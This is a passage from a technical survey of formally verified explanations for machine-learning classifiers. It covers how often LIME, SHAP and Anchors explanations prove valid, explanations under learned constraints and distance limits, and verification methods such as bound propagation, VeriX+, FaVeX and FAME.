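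Exact counting was infeasible even for networks with about 25 units per layer, so the researchers used ApproxMC3, a program that estimates the number of solutions. With their settings, each estimate is guaranteed only an 80% or higher chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. Precision is the ratio of two such counts, so its estimate could be badly wrong. But earlier tests of the program had found errors of around 4%, and the researchers saw similar accuracy in their preliminary experiments.

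Anchors generated explanations for 300 random inputs from each of three datasets, with an average reported precision of about 0.99 on each dataset. The table shows the average difference between the reported and the counted precision, first over all inputs that fit the rule and then over those that also share at least half of their remaining features with the input being explained.

| Dataset | All inputs | Nearby inputs |
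|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |

According to Ignatiev, the rules' precision, counted over all inputs, averaged 0.67 on adult, 0.87 on lending and 0.75 on recidivism. Exceptions were not rare for these networks. On the adult data, about a third of the combinations that fitted a typical rule received the other prediction.

The count gives every combination of feature values the same weight, whereas Anchors fills in the free features from rows of real data. Narodytska and colleagues treat the two resulting precisions as the same quantity, but they are equal only if real data is uniformly distributed. A rule can hold for 99% of realistic applicants and 67% of all possible ones. The differences therefore don't show that Anchors' precision estimates were off by these amounts, and the high precision on held-out data in the original Anchors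 experiments supports this interpretation.

Judging from the counts, failure rates also seem to depend on the model as well as the data. A valid rule has a precision of 1 and an invalid rule has a precision of at least 0, so an average precision of 0.87 on lending means at least 13% of the rules were invalid, if the counts are accurate. In the audit of boosted trees, only 3% of the Anchors rules for lending were invalid.

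### Turning weights into rules

LIME and SHAP give each feature a weight. A list of weights can't be valid or invalid on its own, so researchers have to turn it into a rule before they can test it. How they do this affects how often the explanation passes the check.

Unlike the 2019 audit, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, kept every feature whose weight favoured the prediction, however small the weight. Their study is also much broader, with 24 public datasets. They divided numerical features into four, five or six intervals, which gave 62 versions of the data. They trained three types of model on each version, including decision lists (sequences of if-then rules). The table shows the average share of valid explanations when every combination of feature values counts as a possible input.

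| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.1% | 38.3% | 8.2% |
| SHAP | 49.5% | 72.9% | 58.9% |
| Anchors | 24.0% | 13.9% | 6.6% |

SHAP looks far more reliable here than in the audit of five datasets, where at most 40% of its explanations were valid on any dataset except lending. Part of the difference may come from the conversion, because fixing more features can only help a rule pass, and a rule that fixes all of them always passes. Yu and colleagues found that most of the valid explanations from all three methods were much longer than necessary. SHAP's 72.9% therefore reflects the length of the rules as much as the quality of the weights.

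Anchors produces rules directly, so its results are easier to interpret. They confirm on a wider range of data that most of its rules have at least one exception somewhere in the feature space. All of these pass rates rise sharply when the check ignores combinations of feature values that appear never to occur.

### Later tests

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) compared a verified method for neural networks with two sampling methods, Anchors and SIS. It reports that the sampling methods were faster, but at most 25% of their explanations were sufficient for the prediction. This is consistent with the earlier results for Anchors on binarized networks. Anchors dates from 2018 and SIS from 2019, so the comparison is weak evidence about more recent explainers.

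*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) examines boosted trees that predict whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. For one site, SHAP attributed the prediction mainly to a nearby free face (an exposed bank or cliff), strong shaking and a steep slope. An engineer would probably find this explanation convincing. SHAP ranked groundwater depth last, but the groundwater at the site was more than 5 metres down, and the prediction broke one of the physical requirements that the study had set for the model.

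The solver tested the model against a physical requirement and didn't test a rule derived from SHAP, so this doesn't count as an invalid explanation in the sense used here. Groundwater's low rank may even be accurate, because a faithful explanation should show a small contribution if the model gives groundwater too little weight. An engineer who reads only the top of the list will then miss the fault.

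### Agreement between rankings

Another kind of study compares the features that different methods identify as important. *Extending XReason* (Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar, 2025) extends a tool that computes abductive explanations for boosted trees. It applies the extended tool to a model that detects network attacks from 18 features, and compares the explanations with SHAP and LIME rankings.

Every feature in the abductive explanation was given rank 1, and all the others were given the next rank. This ranking was compared with those from SHAP and LIME using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME, with individual values from −0.70 to 0.72. Two other measures of agreement were also low.

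This test doesn't check whether any explanation from SHAP or LIME is valid, although Jemaa and colleagues present it as a test of correctness. The scale is also misleading, because a reference with only two ranks can't correlate perfectly with a full ranking of 18 features. Even if SHAP ranked every feature of the abductive explanation above all the others, the correlation could reach at most 0.87, assuming no ties in SHAP's ranking. With three features in the abductive explanation, the maximum would be about 0.65.

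A prediction can also have several abductive explanations, and the comparison uses only one. The prediction for the student with four marks of 10 has two, {project} and {quiz, exam}. If the tool returned {project}, a ranking with the quiz and exam as the top two would correlate negatively with it, even though fixing those two marks at 10 guarantees the A.

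## Which inputs and which outputs the guarantee should cover

A solver looking for a counterexample searches every combination of feature values, including impossible ones, such as a husband who has never married or a customer whose account is older than the customer. One impossible counterexample is enough to make an explanation invalid, and repairing the explanation may add a condition that no real case needs. Some researchers therefore want the guarantee to cover only inputs that can occur, or only inputs close to the instance. They still require a proof that the explanation holds for every input in that smaller set.

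The definition of validity changes in one place. If C(x) means that input x satisfies the known constraints, an interval explanation is valid under those constraints when

∀x ∈ F: [ C(x) and l_j ≤ x_j ≤ u_j for each listed feature j ] → κ(x) = c

and the instance itself satisfies C. Without that last condition, an instance that breaks a constraint could have a box with no admitted inputs in it, and the box would then be "valid" for every class at once. The check hardly changes either. Yu and colleagues hand the constraints to the solver along with the model, the box and the condition "not c", which works for any set of constraints joined by "and".

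If the university caps homework marks at 8, the invalid explanation "Q in [0, 7] and R in [7, 8.8], therefore B" becomes valid, because the highest possible coursework mark in the box falls from 9.1 to 2.1 + 6 + 0.8 = 8.9. The cap removes the exceptions, which were so rare that 10,000 random samples would probably have missed them. The quiz range can now extend to just below 7⅓, up from a limit of 6⅔.

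Adding constraints never makes a valid explanation invalid, because it only removes some of the inputs the guarantee has to cover. But a constraint could admit only the rows of a dataset, and "valid" would then mean the same as "plausible" in Amgoud's sense. How useful the guarantee is therefore depends on where the constraints come from.

Some constraints hold by construction. If an online form rejects homework marks above 8, no such mark can reach the model. Constraints based on facts about the world are less reliable. A hospital that registers a transgender man as male can have a pregnant male patient in its records, even though this literature often uses "men can't be pregnant" as an example of a constraint. Typing errors also produce impossible inputs, which the model will classify like any others. It is safest to enforce the constraint in software, so that the model never makes a prediction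 for an input that violates it.

### Constraints learned from data

Nobody has written down all the constraints for most datasets, so in 2022 Yu and colleagues extracted them automatically. Their method works as follows:

1. Remove the column with the class, leaving only the features.
2. Pick one value of one feature, such as "status = married", and treat it as a class to be predicted from the other features.
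3. Use a MaxSAT solver to list if-then rules for that value that hold in every row of the training data and contain no unnecessary conditions. One such rule is "if relationship = husband, then status = married".
4. Block rules that repeat an earlier one in another form. "If married and male, then husband" is logically the same as "if male and not a husband, then not married".
5. Repeat for every value of every feature.

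Each rule had at most five conditions, counting the conclusion, and an average of 1,964 rules were found per dataset. Using the rules to recheck explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchors made a large difference. The table shows the average share of valid explanations without and with the rules.

| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
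| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |
| Anchors | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |

On most datasets, at least 40% of SHAP's explanations were valid without the extracted constraints. With them, more than 80% were valid on the vast majority of datasets. Anchors gained the most on boosted trees and binarized networks. Anchors samples from real rows, so most of the exceptions it overlooks should be combinations that don't appear in real data. Even so, more than a quarter of its rules had a counterexample that satisfied every extracted constraint.

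Under the constraints, abductive explanations became shorter. On the adult income data, the smallest ones for a binarized network went from 7.5 features to 3.0 on average. For boosted trees on the lending data, they went only from 2.0 to 1.8. Contrastive explanations became longer, because a change that is impossible by itself no longer counts. In the paper's example, changing one man's status to "married" would switch the prediction, but his record also lists him as living outside a family, so both entries have to change.

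Ignoring some inputs in the check could only raise pass rates or leave them unchanged, so the increase alone doesn't show that the new figures are more accurate. Yu and colleagues say they are, assuming the extracted knowledge is valid. Each rule was right for about 99% of held-out cases, but the errors add up across rules. In a dataset with 2,000 rules that each fail on 0.9% of new cases, a new case breaks 18 rules on average. The violations may be concentrated in a few unusual people, but the guarantee doesn't cover anyone who breaks even one rule.

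The model predicts a low income for the man in the example because he is male, isn't a husband and isn't married. The paper drops his marital status from the explanation by using the constraint "if male and not in a family, then separated". The constraint holds in the paper's six-row table, where only one man fits the description, but it is false in general. The shorter explanation, "male and not in a family, therefore low income", fails for a married man whose record says he lives outside a family, since the model predicts a high income for anyone married.

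If a proof relies on a constraint learned from data, it is still exact about the model, but the constraint itself is uncertain. Suppose we infer the homework cap from 100 students, none of whom scored above 8. We can then be 95% confident only that fewer than 3% of students will score above 8.

The paper also offers a partial remedy. After finding an explanation, the program removes the constraints one at a time and keeps only those the explanation needs to be valid. A reader can then see "male and not in a family, therefore low income, assuming that all such men are separated" and reject it. I expect this to help more than raising rule accuracy by another percentage point, since people can often recognise a false rule about marriage at a glance.

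### Explanations that owe their validity to a constraint

Even a true constraint can make an explanation valid when it cites only a feature the model doesn't use. Cooper and Amgoud, in *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints*, give a model with two yes/no features that predicts 1 exactly when the first feature is 0. Suppose the second feature must be 1 whenever the first is 1. An input with 0 for its second feature must then have 0 for its first, so "second feature = 0, therefore the prediction is 1" is valid under the constraint. It is also minimal, although the model doesn't use the second feature. Cooper and Amgoud call such explanations superfluous.

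Other explanations are redundant. If a model predicts 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant, and the constraints allow only women to be pregnant, the prediction for a pregnant woman has two minimal explanations, "woman" and "pregnant". The second adds nothing because the first already covers everyone who is pregnant.

The number of these explanations can be very large. Suppose a model with 20 yes/no features uses only the last one, and a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when at least 10 of the other 19 are 1. If every feature in the input is 1, fixing any 10 of those 19 guarantees the prediction. The input therefore has 92,378 minimal explanations besides the one that names the feature the model uses.

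To remove superfluous explanations, Cooper and Amgoud keep a valid explanation only if no other valid explanation of the same prediction covers all the same inputs and at least one more. In the two-feature example, "first feature = 0" covers two of the three possible inputs and "second feature = 0" covers only one of those two, so they discard the second explanation. The same test leaves "woman" in the second example and the last feature in the third.

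Coverage doesn't always distinguish the feature a model uses from one that accompanies it. If two features always have the same value, explanations based on either cover the same inputs, and Cooper and Amgoud's strictest definition keeps one of them, which could be either. The coverage test also takes more computation than an ordinary validity check, because the program has to rule out every broader explanation as well as every counterexample. Cooper and Amgoud suggest using a sample of admitted inputs to reduce the computation, but then the guarantee doesn't extend to inputs outside the sample.

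Measuring the size of an interval explanation requires the same care. Widening the homework range from [0, 8] to [0, 10] makes the box 25% larger but, because of the cap, adds no students.

### Only inputs near the instance

A different way to limit the guarantee is to admit only inputs within some distance ε of the instance v. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Distance-Restricted Explanations*, define this for abductive explanations:

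∀x ∈ F: [ x_j = v_j for each j in the set, and ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε ] → κ(x) = c

In an interval explanation, ranges replace the fixed values. The distance can be the largest change in any feature, the sum of the changes, or the number of features that change. If it is the number of features that change and the radius equals the total number of features, the distance limit excludes no input, which gives the original definition.

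The radius determines how many features an explanation needs. Here is what happens for the student with marks of (5, 10, 5, 8) when distance means the largest change in any mark:

| Radius | Marks that must stay fixed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | None |
| From 1 to below 2.5 | Project |
| From 2.5 to below 3⅓ | Project and quiz, or project and homework |
| 3⅓ or more | Project and quiz |

If every mark changes by less than 1, the grade cannot change and there is nothing to explain. Once the radius reaches 1, the project mark can rise to 9, so the explanation has to fix it. At 2.5, the quiz and homework marks can both rise to 7.5, which together give an A. Beyond 3⅓, the quiz mark alone can give an A, and the explanation is the same as the one found with no distance limit.

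Izza and colleagues prove that a set of features that is sufficient at one radius is also sufficient at every smaller one, but it may no longer be minimal. For example, "project and quiz" still guarantees the grade at a radius of 2, but the quiz is no longer needed.

These explanations are closely related to adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that alter the prediction. A counterexample within the radius is an adversarial example that leaves the explanation's features unchanged, so researchers can compute explanations with existing tools for finding adversarial examples. That is a large part of the appeal, because those tools have improved quickly for neural networks. Izza and colleagues also allow constraints and a distance limit together, in which case the solver looks for an input that satisfies C, lies within ε and has a different prediction.

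A guarantee that covers only nearby inputs suits a case like a blood pressure reading that may be off by a few points. A loan officer who applies an explanation to the next customer needs a broader guarantee, because that customer may differ from the first in age, income and job. The radius also has to make sense in the units of the data. One point on an exam and one year of age are both "a change of 1", and rescaling either feature changes which inputs are nearby.

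Leaving out the radius would mislead readers. The explanation "Q in [0, 7] and R in [7, 8.8], therefore B" is valid for all students whose marks each differ from the original student's by less than 4. But a quiz mark of 0 differs from the original student's by 5, so the guarantee doesn't cover all of the stated range.

### Explanations that cover most of an image

With images, a distance limit is almost always needed, since few people care what a network would predict if most of the pixels were random noise. Researchers typically fix some pixels, let each of the others change by up to ε, and call the fixed pixels a robust explanation. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) show a robust explanation for a handwritten digit with ε = 0.25 that covers a large part of the image, which they consider "too large to be meaningful".

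The verifier is part of the reason. If it runs out of time on a pixel, the standard method adds that pixel to the explanation to be safe. The result is valid but not minimal, and a reader can't tell which pixels affect the prediction and which were added only because the verifier ran out of time.

De Palma and colleagues propose to separate the two by sorting the features into invariants, which the verifier has proved safe to change; counterfactuals, for which it has found an input with a different prediction; and unknowns. Once a feature is classed as unknown, later searches for counterexamples may change it too. In their example digit, the counterfactual pixels form a small group that points to a recognisable change in its shape.

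A small network for breast cancer data, with nine inputs, shows how the sorting works. The standard method returns features 6, 7 and 9, although the verifier timed out on 7 and 9. The new method returns 6, 8 and 9 as counterfactuals and 7 as unknown. The standard method had proved that changing features 1 to 5 and 8 together can't alter the prediction. The new search found a counterexample by allowing changes to those features and to feature 7, so the counterexample must involve feature 7. The evidence against feature 8 therefore depends on feature 7, which casts doubt on De Palma and colleagues' description of the counterfactuals as more important to the prediction than feature 7.

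The split is still more informative than a single block of pixels, and the counterfactuals and unknowns together remain a valid explanation within the radius ε. But the size of an image explanation depends on ε as well as on the network. If ε is small enough, no pixel needs to be fixed and the explanation is empty.

### One explanation for several people

Sometimes the inputs of interest are a particular group, such as five patients with similar records and the same diagnosis. *Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples*, an anonymous paper under review, starts with a single instance. It gives every feature a range of fixed width around the instance, then deletes the features that aren't needed. The usual order is to find the features first and widen their ranges afterwards.

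For the student with a B, ranges of 0.8 on either side give "Q in [4.2, 5.8] and R in [7.2, 8.8]" after five checks. Deletion followed by widening in steps of 0.2 takes 28 checks, but the resulting explanation covers 11.9% of the feature space rather than 2.6%. This trade-off is close to the paper's results for small neural networks, where the fixed-width boxes reached up to 20–50% of the volume of the widened ones and took between a quarter and a thirtieth of the time. If the width is too large, no explanation exists. With ranges of 1 on either side, the project mark could reach 9, and even listing all four marks wouldn't guarantee a B.

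To explain a group, the method applies the same procedure to the group's average. The width of each range is a multiple of the feature's standard deviation within the group. The resulting box is valid for the average, but the members may not be in it. Take three students who all get a B:

| Student | Quiz | Exam | Homework | Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 7.5 |
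| 3 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 8.5 |

The three students' average quiz mark is 4.33. With a multiple of 0.3, which the paper uses in an example with digits, the quiz range is roughly 3.8 to 4.8 and contains none of their marks, so the explanation fails the membership condition for all three.

According to the paper, its group explanations weren't formally valid for every member. In the main comparison, the intervals extended at most 0.18 standard deviations either side of the group average. If a feature is normally distributed, about one member in seven falls within an interval that wide. With three independent features of this kind, about one in 340 falls within all three intervals.

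The paper evaluates the explanations by how well they rank features. On the glass data, their rankings had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.75 with those of the individual members, compared with 0.36 for SHAP. This comparison favours the new method because the reference rankings are based on how often each feature appears in the members' abductive explanations, which SHAP isn't designed to measure. The comparison also doesn't test whether the ranges apply to anyone.

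A more direct method would be to start with the smallest box that contains the whole group. For the three students, this box covers quiz marks from 2 to 6, exam marks from 7 to 10, homework marks from 5 to 9 and project marks from 7.5 to 8.5. The deletion algorithm can free the exam and homework, which leaves "Q in [2, 6] and R in [7.5, 8.5], therefore B", an explanation that is valid for all three. If the starting box contained a counterexample, the group would be too varied for a single interval explanation and we would have to split it.

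### What should stay the same

These definitions all require the predicted class to stay the same, but they differ in which inputs they cover. We can also change the condition on the output. The table gives four such conditions for the student with a B, whose score is 8, and the quiz and project ranges that satisfy each one over the whole feature space.

| Guarantee for every x in the box | Formula | Quiz | Project | Coverage |
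|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | κ(x) = B | 0 to 6.6 | 7 to 8.8 | 11.9% |
| Never an A | κ(x) ≠ A | 0 to 6.6 | 0 to 8.8 | 58.1% |
| B by a margin of 0.2 | 7.2 ≤ S(x) ≤ 8.8 | 0 to 6 | 7.2 to 8.8 | 9.6% |
| Score within 0.5 of the student's | \|S(x) − 8\| ≤ 0.5 | 0 to 5 | 7.5 to 8.5 | 5.0% |

Excluding a single class is useful when some mistakes are much worse than others. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, give the example of a network that recognises a stop sign. The network is most likely to confuse the sign with a "no passing" sign, but mistaking it for a 60 km/h speed limit would be far more dangerous. An ordinary robust explanation has to exclude both mistakes, and the less dangerous one may determine its size.

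Their method ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the choice between "stop" and "60 km/h". It then uses binary search to find how many of the top pixels can change by up to ε without the speed limit overtaking the stop sign. For a set A of pixels, predicted class y and dangerous class t, the guarantee is

∀x: [ |x_j − v_j| ≤ ε for j in A, and x_j = v_j for every other j ] → s_y(x) > s_t(x)

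where s_y and s_t are the network's scores for the two classes. (The paper also allows other measures of distance.) The listed features are the ones that may change here, whereas an abductive explanation lists those that must stay fixed. Wang and colleagues call this a semifactual explanation: even if these pixels change, the sign won't look more like a speed limit than a stop sign.

The guarantee doesn't show that the network still predicts "stop", because the formula compares only two scores and the score for "no passing" could exceed both. The guarantee also assumes that every other pixel stays fixed, so it doesn't cover a shadow across the whole sign.

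The test behind the guarantee is stricter than the formula. It computes the lowest score that y can have and the highest that t can have, and passes only if y's lowest score is greater. Suppose s_y ranges from 5 to 7 and s_t is always 1 lower. Class y always scores higher, but its lowest score is 5 and the highest score for t is 6, so the test fails. Bounding the difference s_y − s_t directly would avoid this failure.

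Confidence matters when a system sends uncertain cases to a person. An applicant who fits a valid explanation will get the stated prediction, but the model may be so unsure about it that the case goes to manual review. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026), which covers linear models that can decline to classify an input, deals with a closely related situation. To guarantee a confidence of at least τ, we require

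∀x ∈ F: [ x is in the box ] → p_c(x) ≥ τ

where p_c(x) is the probability that the model assigns to class c. If τ is above one half, this also guarantees the class, since no other class can have a higher probability.

Many networks compute these probabilities from scores by the softmax formula, p_c = e^(s_c) / Σ e^(s_k), where the sum runs over all classes. This isn't linear, but with two classes the condition is equivalent to a linear one:

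s_c(x) − s_other(x) ≥ ln( τ / (1 − τ) )

For 90% confidence, the winning score must lead by at least 2.2. With K classes, a lead for s_c of ln( τ(K − 1) / (1 − τ) ) over every rival is enough to guarantee confidence τ, which is about 4.4 for ten classes and 90%. An existing verifier can check this lead the same way it checks the class, but with a larger margin. The larger margin also helps protect the proof against rounding errors. It doesn't make the prediction more likely to be correct, because a network can assign 90% to a class and be wrong half the time.

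For a model that predicts a number, such as a house price, there is no class to preserve. Izza and colleagues point to earlier work by Wu, Wu and Barrett that uses two limits, one on the distance between inputs and one on the change in the output. For an interval explanation of a prediction f(v), the condition is

∀x ∈ F: [ x is in the box ] → |f(x) − f(v)| ≤ d

where d is the tolerance. A small tolerance can require more features. In the grading model, fixing the quiz and project at 5 and 8 still lets the score rise to 8.5, so these two marks are sufficient only for a tolerance of at least 0.5. For a tolerance of 0.1, the explanation must also limit the exam or homework mark. With the quiz still at 5, a homework mark of up to 6 would do.

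## Whether exact checks are affordable for neural networks

Computing an explanation takes about one check per feature. A 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and each check may take time exponential in the number of ReLU units. With a limit of 60 seconds per check, explaining one image could take up to 13 hours. Researchers have tried to make each check faster and to reduce the number of checks. Most of their results on images allow each pixel to change by at most ε, so the guarantees cover only nearby images, not the whole feature space.

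### Bound propagation

The cheapest kind of check pushes the ranges of the inputs through the network, layer by layer, until it has a range for every class score. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, illustrate this with a small network that has two inputs, x₁ between 0 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5, and two ReLU units:

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

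The first class has the score a + b and the second has a − b. For the instance (0.7, 0.2), the scores are 1.4 and 0.4, so the network predicts the first class.

Suppose we want to know whether x₁ = 0.7 is a sufficient reason by itself. With x₂ free, a lies between 0.9 and 1.2 and b between 0.2 and 0.5. We add the lower bounds, then the upper bounds, to find that the first score lies between 1.1 and 1.7. The second score is lowest when a is low and b is high, and it lies between 0.4 and 1.0. The first score is therefore always higher than the second, so a handful of additions proves the explanation valid.

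These ranges contain every value the network can produce, so a proof of this kind is sound, but they may also contain values the network can't produce. For the box "x₁ in [0.3, 0.7] and x₂ = 0.2", a lies in [0.5, 0.9] and b in [0.1, 0.5], which gives [0.6, 1.4] for the first score and [0, 0.8] for the second. The ranges overlap, so the verifier returns "unknown". The box is still valid, because the first score exceeds the second by (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b, which is at least 0.2. Bound propagation doesn't establish this because it uses a = 0.5 for the lowest first score and a = 0.9 for the highest second score, although a has only one value for any given input.

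Loose bounds also make interval explanations narrower. With x₂ free, the model predicts the first class whenever x₁ is greater than x₂, so "x₁ above 0.5" is valid. Simple bound propagation can prove this only for x₁ above ⅔, so the explanation loses the values between 0.5 and ⅔, a sixth of the range.

Splitting the problem can recover the loss. If we cut the range [0.3, 0.7] at 0.45, the first score is at least 0.6 and the second at most 0.55 in the lower part. In the upper part, the first is at least 0.9 and the second at most 0.65. The first score is higher in both parts, so the whole box is valid. Verifiers for larger networks usually split on whether a unit is on or off, which is called branch and bound. This method always reaches an answer eventually, but the number of parts can double with every split, so in practice the program stops at a time limit and returns "unknown".

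CROWN, a widely used verifier, instead keeps each bound as a formula in the inputs. In the example both units are always on, so the difference between the scores is 2x₁ − 2x₂, which is never below 0.2. If a unit could be on or off, CROWN replaces its bent line with straight lines above and below it, which makes the bounds somewhat loose again.

Gomes and colleagues use the simple ranges first and call an exact solver only when these fail. They also give the solver the ranges, so it needs no on/off variable for any unit that the ranges show to be always on or always off. Their networks have 3 to 8 layers of 3 to 16 units, and their explanations hold over the whole feature space. For digits with 64 pixels and a network of six layers of 12 units, an explanation took 2.1 seconds on average, compared with 19.5 seconds for the solver alone. For digits with 784 pixels and six layers of 8 units,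 it took 126 seconds instead of 459.

The method was slower than the solver alone on 8 of the 14 networks, most of them small. On the last network, the solver's total time for 20 explanations fell from 9,152 to 0.13 seconds, but producing the explanations still took 2,513 seconds, nearly all of it outside the solver. Gomes and colleagues nevertheless call the overhead of the extra steps minimal.

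### What an "unknown" does to an explanation

If a check returns "unknown", the explainer has to keep the feature or stop widening its range. The resulting explanation is valid but may not be minimal, as with the image explanations described earlier. If the verifier always returned "unknown", the explanation would fix every feature at the instance's value. It would be valid but useless, because it would cover only that instance.

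### Better orders and fewer checks

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied the deletion algorithm to image classifiers. To order the pixels, it changes each one drastically, for example from black to white, and starts with those that affect the network's confidence least.

Its successor, VeriX+, orders the pixels using ε, the same size of change that the explanation covers. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, let one pixel at a time vary by ε, compute a lower bound on the predicted class's score, and begin with the pixels for which this bound is highest. VeriX+ also tests pixels in batches. If a batch passes, all its pixels become free after a single check. If it fails, the program halves it and tries again. For 1,024 pixels this takes 2 checks if no pixel matters and 1,535 if they all do, so batches save time only when explanations are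 small. Within each check, VeriX+ tests the most likely rival class first, since a counterexample is most likely to turn up there.

The table shows averages for fully connected networks (FC), convolutional networks (CNN) and two transformers. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter across the whole image, and transformers are the architecture behind language models. The images of traffic signs and objects are small and in colour.

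| Network | VeriX: features | VeriX: seconds | VeriX+: features | VeriX+: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, FC | 186.7 | 92 | 179.5 | 28 |
| Digits, CNN | 105.7 | 439 | 100.8 | 42 |
| Traffic signs, FC | 529.4 | 615 | 333.6 | 150 |
| Traffic signs, CNN | 569.0 | 1,898 | 355.8 | 251 |
| Objects, FC | 588.9 | 438 | 465.8 | 239 |
| Objects, CNN | 664.8 | 1,617 | 553.5 | 371 |
| Aircraft taxiing, transformer | 150.2 | 749 | 91.2 | 378 |
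| Film reviews, transformer | 20.0 | 161 | 15.0 | 37 |

The new order makes the explanations smaller, and the batches account for most of the time saved. But the image classifiers are tiny. The fully connected network for digits has two hidden layers of ten units each, and De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban say that minimal explanations had been feasible for networks with 20 to 60 ReLU units.

The film reviews look like an exception, with explanations averaging only 15 tokens for reviews of more than 500, but the average is low partly because the researchers left out every review whose explanation had 50 tokens or more. The guarantee also concerns only small shifts in the vectors that represent words, so it covers replacing a word only if the new word's vector lies within the permitted distance of the old one. Wu and colleagues say the method doesn't yet scale to large language models.

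### Keeping the unknowns in play

Batches stop helping when explanations are large, because most batches fail. FaVeX, the algorithm in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, therefore uses batches only until a single pixel fails, then checks the rest one at a time. Consecutive checks differ by one pixel, so FaVeX speeds up the search for counterexamples by starting from the input that came closest to changing the prediction in the previous check and varying only the new pixel. On a network with 20 ReLU units, an explanation for a traffic sign took 26 seconds, compared with 345 seconds using batches alone and 518 seconds checking one pixel at a time. All three methods returned explanations of the same average size.

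The larger networks needed the changed definition described earlier, which separates pixels with a counterexample from pixels left unknown. De Palma and colleagues tested it on CNN-3, with about 24,600 ReLU units, and CNN-7, with about 230,000. They averaged results over ten images per dataset for CNN-3 and three for CNN-7, with 60 seconds per check.

| Network and images | Standard: pixels | Standard: minutes | New: with counterexample | New: unknown | New: minutes |
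|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, digits | 247.8 | 45 | 160.3 | 94.4 | 10 |
| CNN-3, objects | 461.0 | 150 | 210.4 | 251.7 | 19 |
| CNN-7, digits | 452.0 | 239 | 207.3 | 249.3 | 74 |
| CNN-7, objects | 730.7 | 425 | 467.0 | 266.3 | 109 |

The standard method found no counterexamples on these networks. It kept every pixel in its explanations because the verifier had failed to reach an answer, so four hours of computation on a digit did not show whether any of the 452 pixels mattered.

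FaVeX finds counterexamples quickly because it lets the unknown pixels keep varying, which gives the search more ways to change the prediction. But this also makes further proofs unlikely, because any later proof would have to cover all the inputs on which the verifier has already run out of time. Fewer proofs can leave more pixels in the explanation, but the explanations grew by less than 3%, probably because the pixels that are easiest to free come first.

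### Freeing many pixels with one set of bounds

The deletion algorithm checks features one at a time because two features that can each vary safely alone may not be safe to vary together, like the quiz and project marks of the student with four tens. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these sequential checks by treating the task as a budgeting problem.

At the instance, each rival class trails the predicted class by some amount, and this is its budget. Linear bounds on the network show how much of that gap each pixel could close at worst, and this is the pixel's cost. Any set of pixels can be freed together if its total cost stays within every rival's budget. In the paper's example, two rivals have budgets of 10 and 20, and three features have these costs:

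| Feature | Cost for rival 1 | Cost for rival 2 | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| Third | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME starts by freeing the third feature, which has the smallest share. Also freeing the first brings the totals to 5 and 11, still within budget. Freeing the second as well would bring the total for rival 1 to 12, which is over budget, so the second feature stays in the explanation.

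The bounds are loose when every pixel may vary, so FAME computes them assuming that only a limited number do. It frees a batch of pixels no larger than that limit, recomputes the bounds with that batch free, and repeats until it can't free any more. The paper calls the result an abstract explanation. It is valid for the real network, but minimal only in the sense that FAME can't use these bounds to show that another pixel can be freed. An exact solver can then try to shorten it.

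| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME | FAME, then exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, FC | 280.2 pixels, 14 s | 225.1 pixels, 9 s | 224.4 pixels, 14 s |
| Digits, CNN | 159.8 pixels, 57 s | 122.1 pixels, 6 s | 113.5 pixels, 34 s |
| Traffic signs, FC | 313.4 pixels, 56 s | 332.7 pixels, 5 s | 332.7 pixels, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, CNN | 338.3 pixels, 185 s | 322.4 pixels, 7 s | 322.4 pixels, 138 s |

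The exact solver removed fewer than nine pixels on average from any of these explanations, so using only the faster bounds would have left them only slightly larger. The paper's text gives much larger distances to a minimal explanation, 44 and 104 pixels for the two digit networks. These appear to be upper limits, counting the pixels that no attack had shown to be necessary before the exact solver began.

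The claim that FAME's explanations are consistently smaller than those of VeriX+ is weaker. It fails on one of the four networks. On the first network, with the same ε, the VeriX+ paper reports an average of 179.5 pixels, well below FAME's 225. The two papers may have averaged over different images, but their averages for VeriX+ differ by 100 pixels, which is more than the improvement FAME reports.

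FAME's hardest test was ResNet-2B, a network with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. On images of objects with 1,024 pixels, a single set of bounds freed only 5.5 pixels. Repeating the process freed 476 and took 32 minutes on a data-centre GPU. The exact solver ran out of time or memory, so the gap to a minimal explanation is unknown. Boumazouza and colleagues also report that the complete method freed 241 pixels, although its last stage can only add to the number freed. The explanation covers roughly half or three quarters of the image, depending on which figure is used.

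### The largest networks so far

CNN-7 is the largest network in these studies, with seven layers, about 230,000 ReLU units and 17.2 million parameters. De Palma and colleagues released their results for it in December 2025. ResNet-2B, from March 2026, has a more complicated structure but is much smaller.

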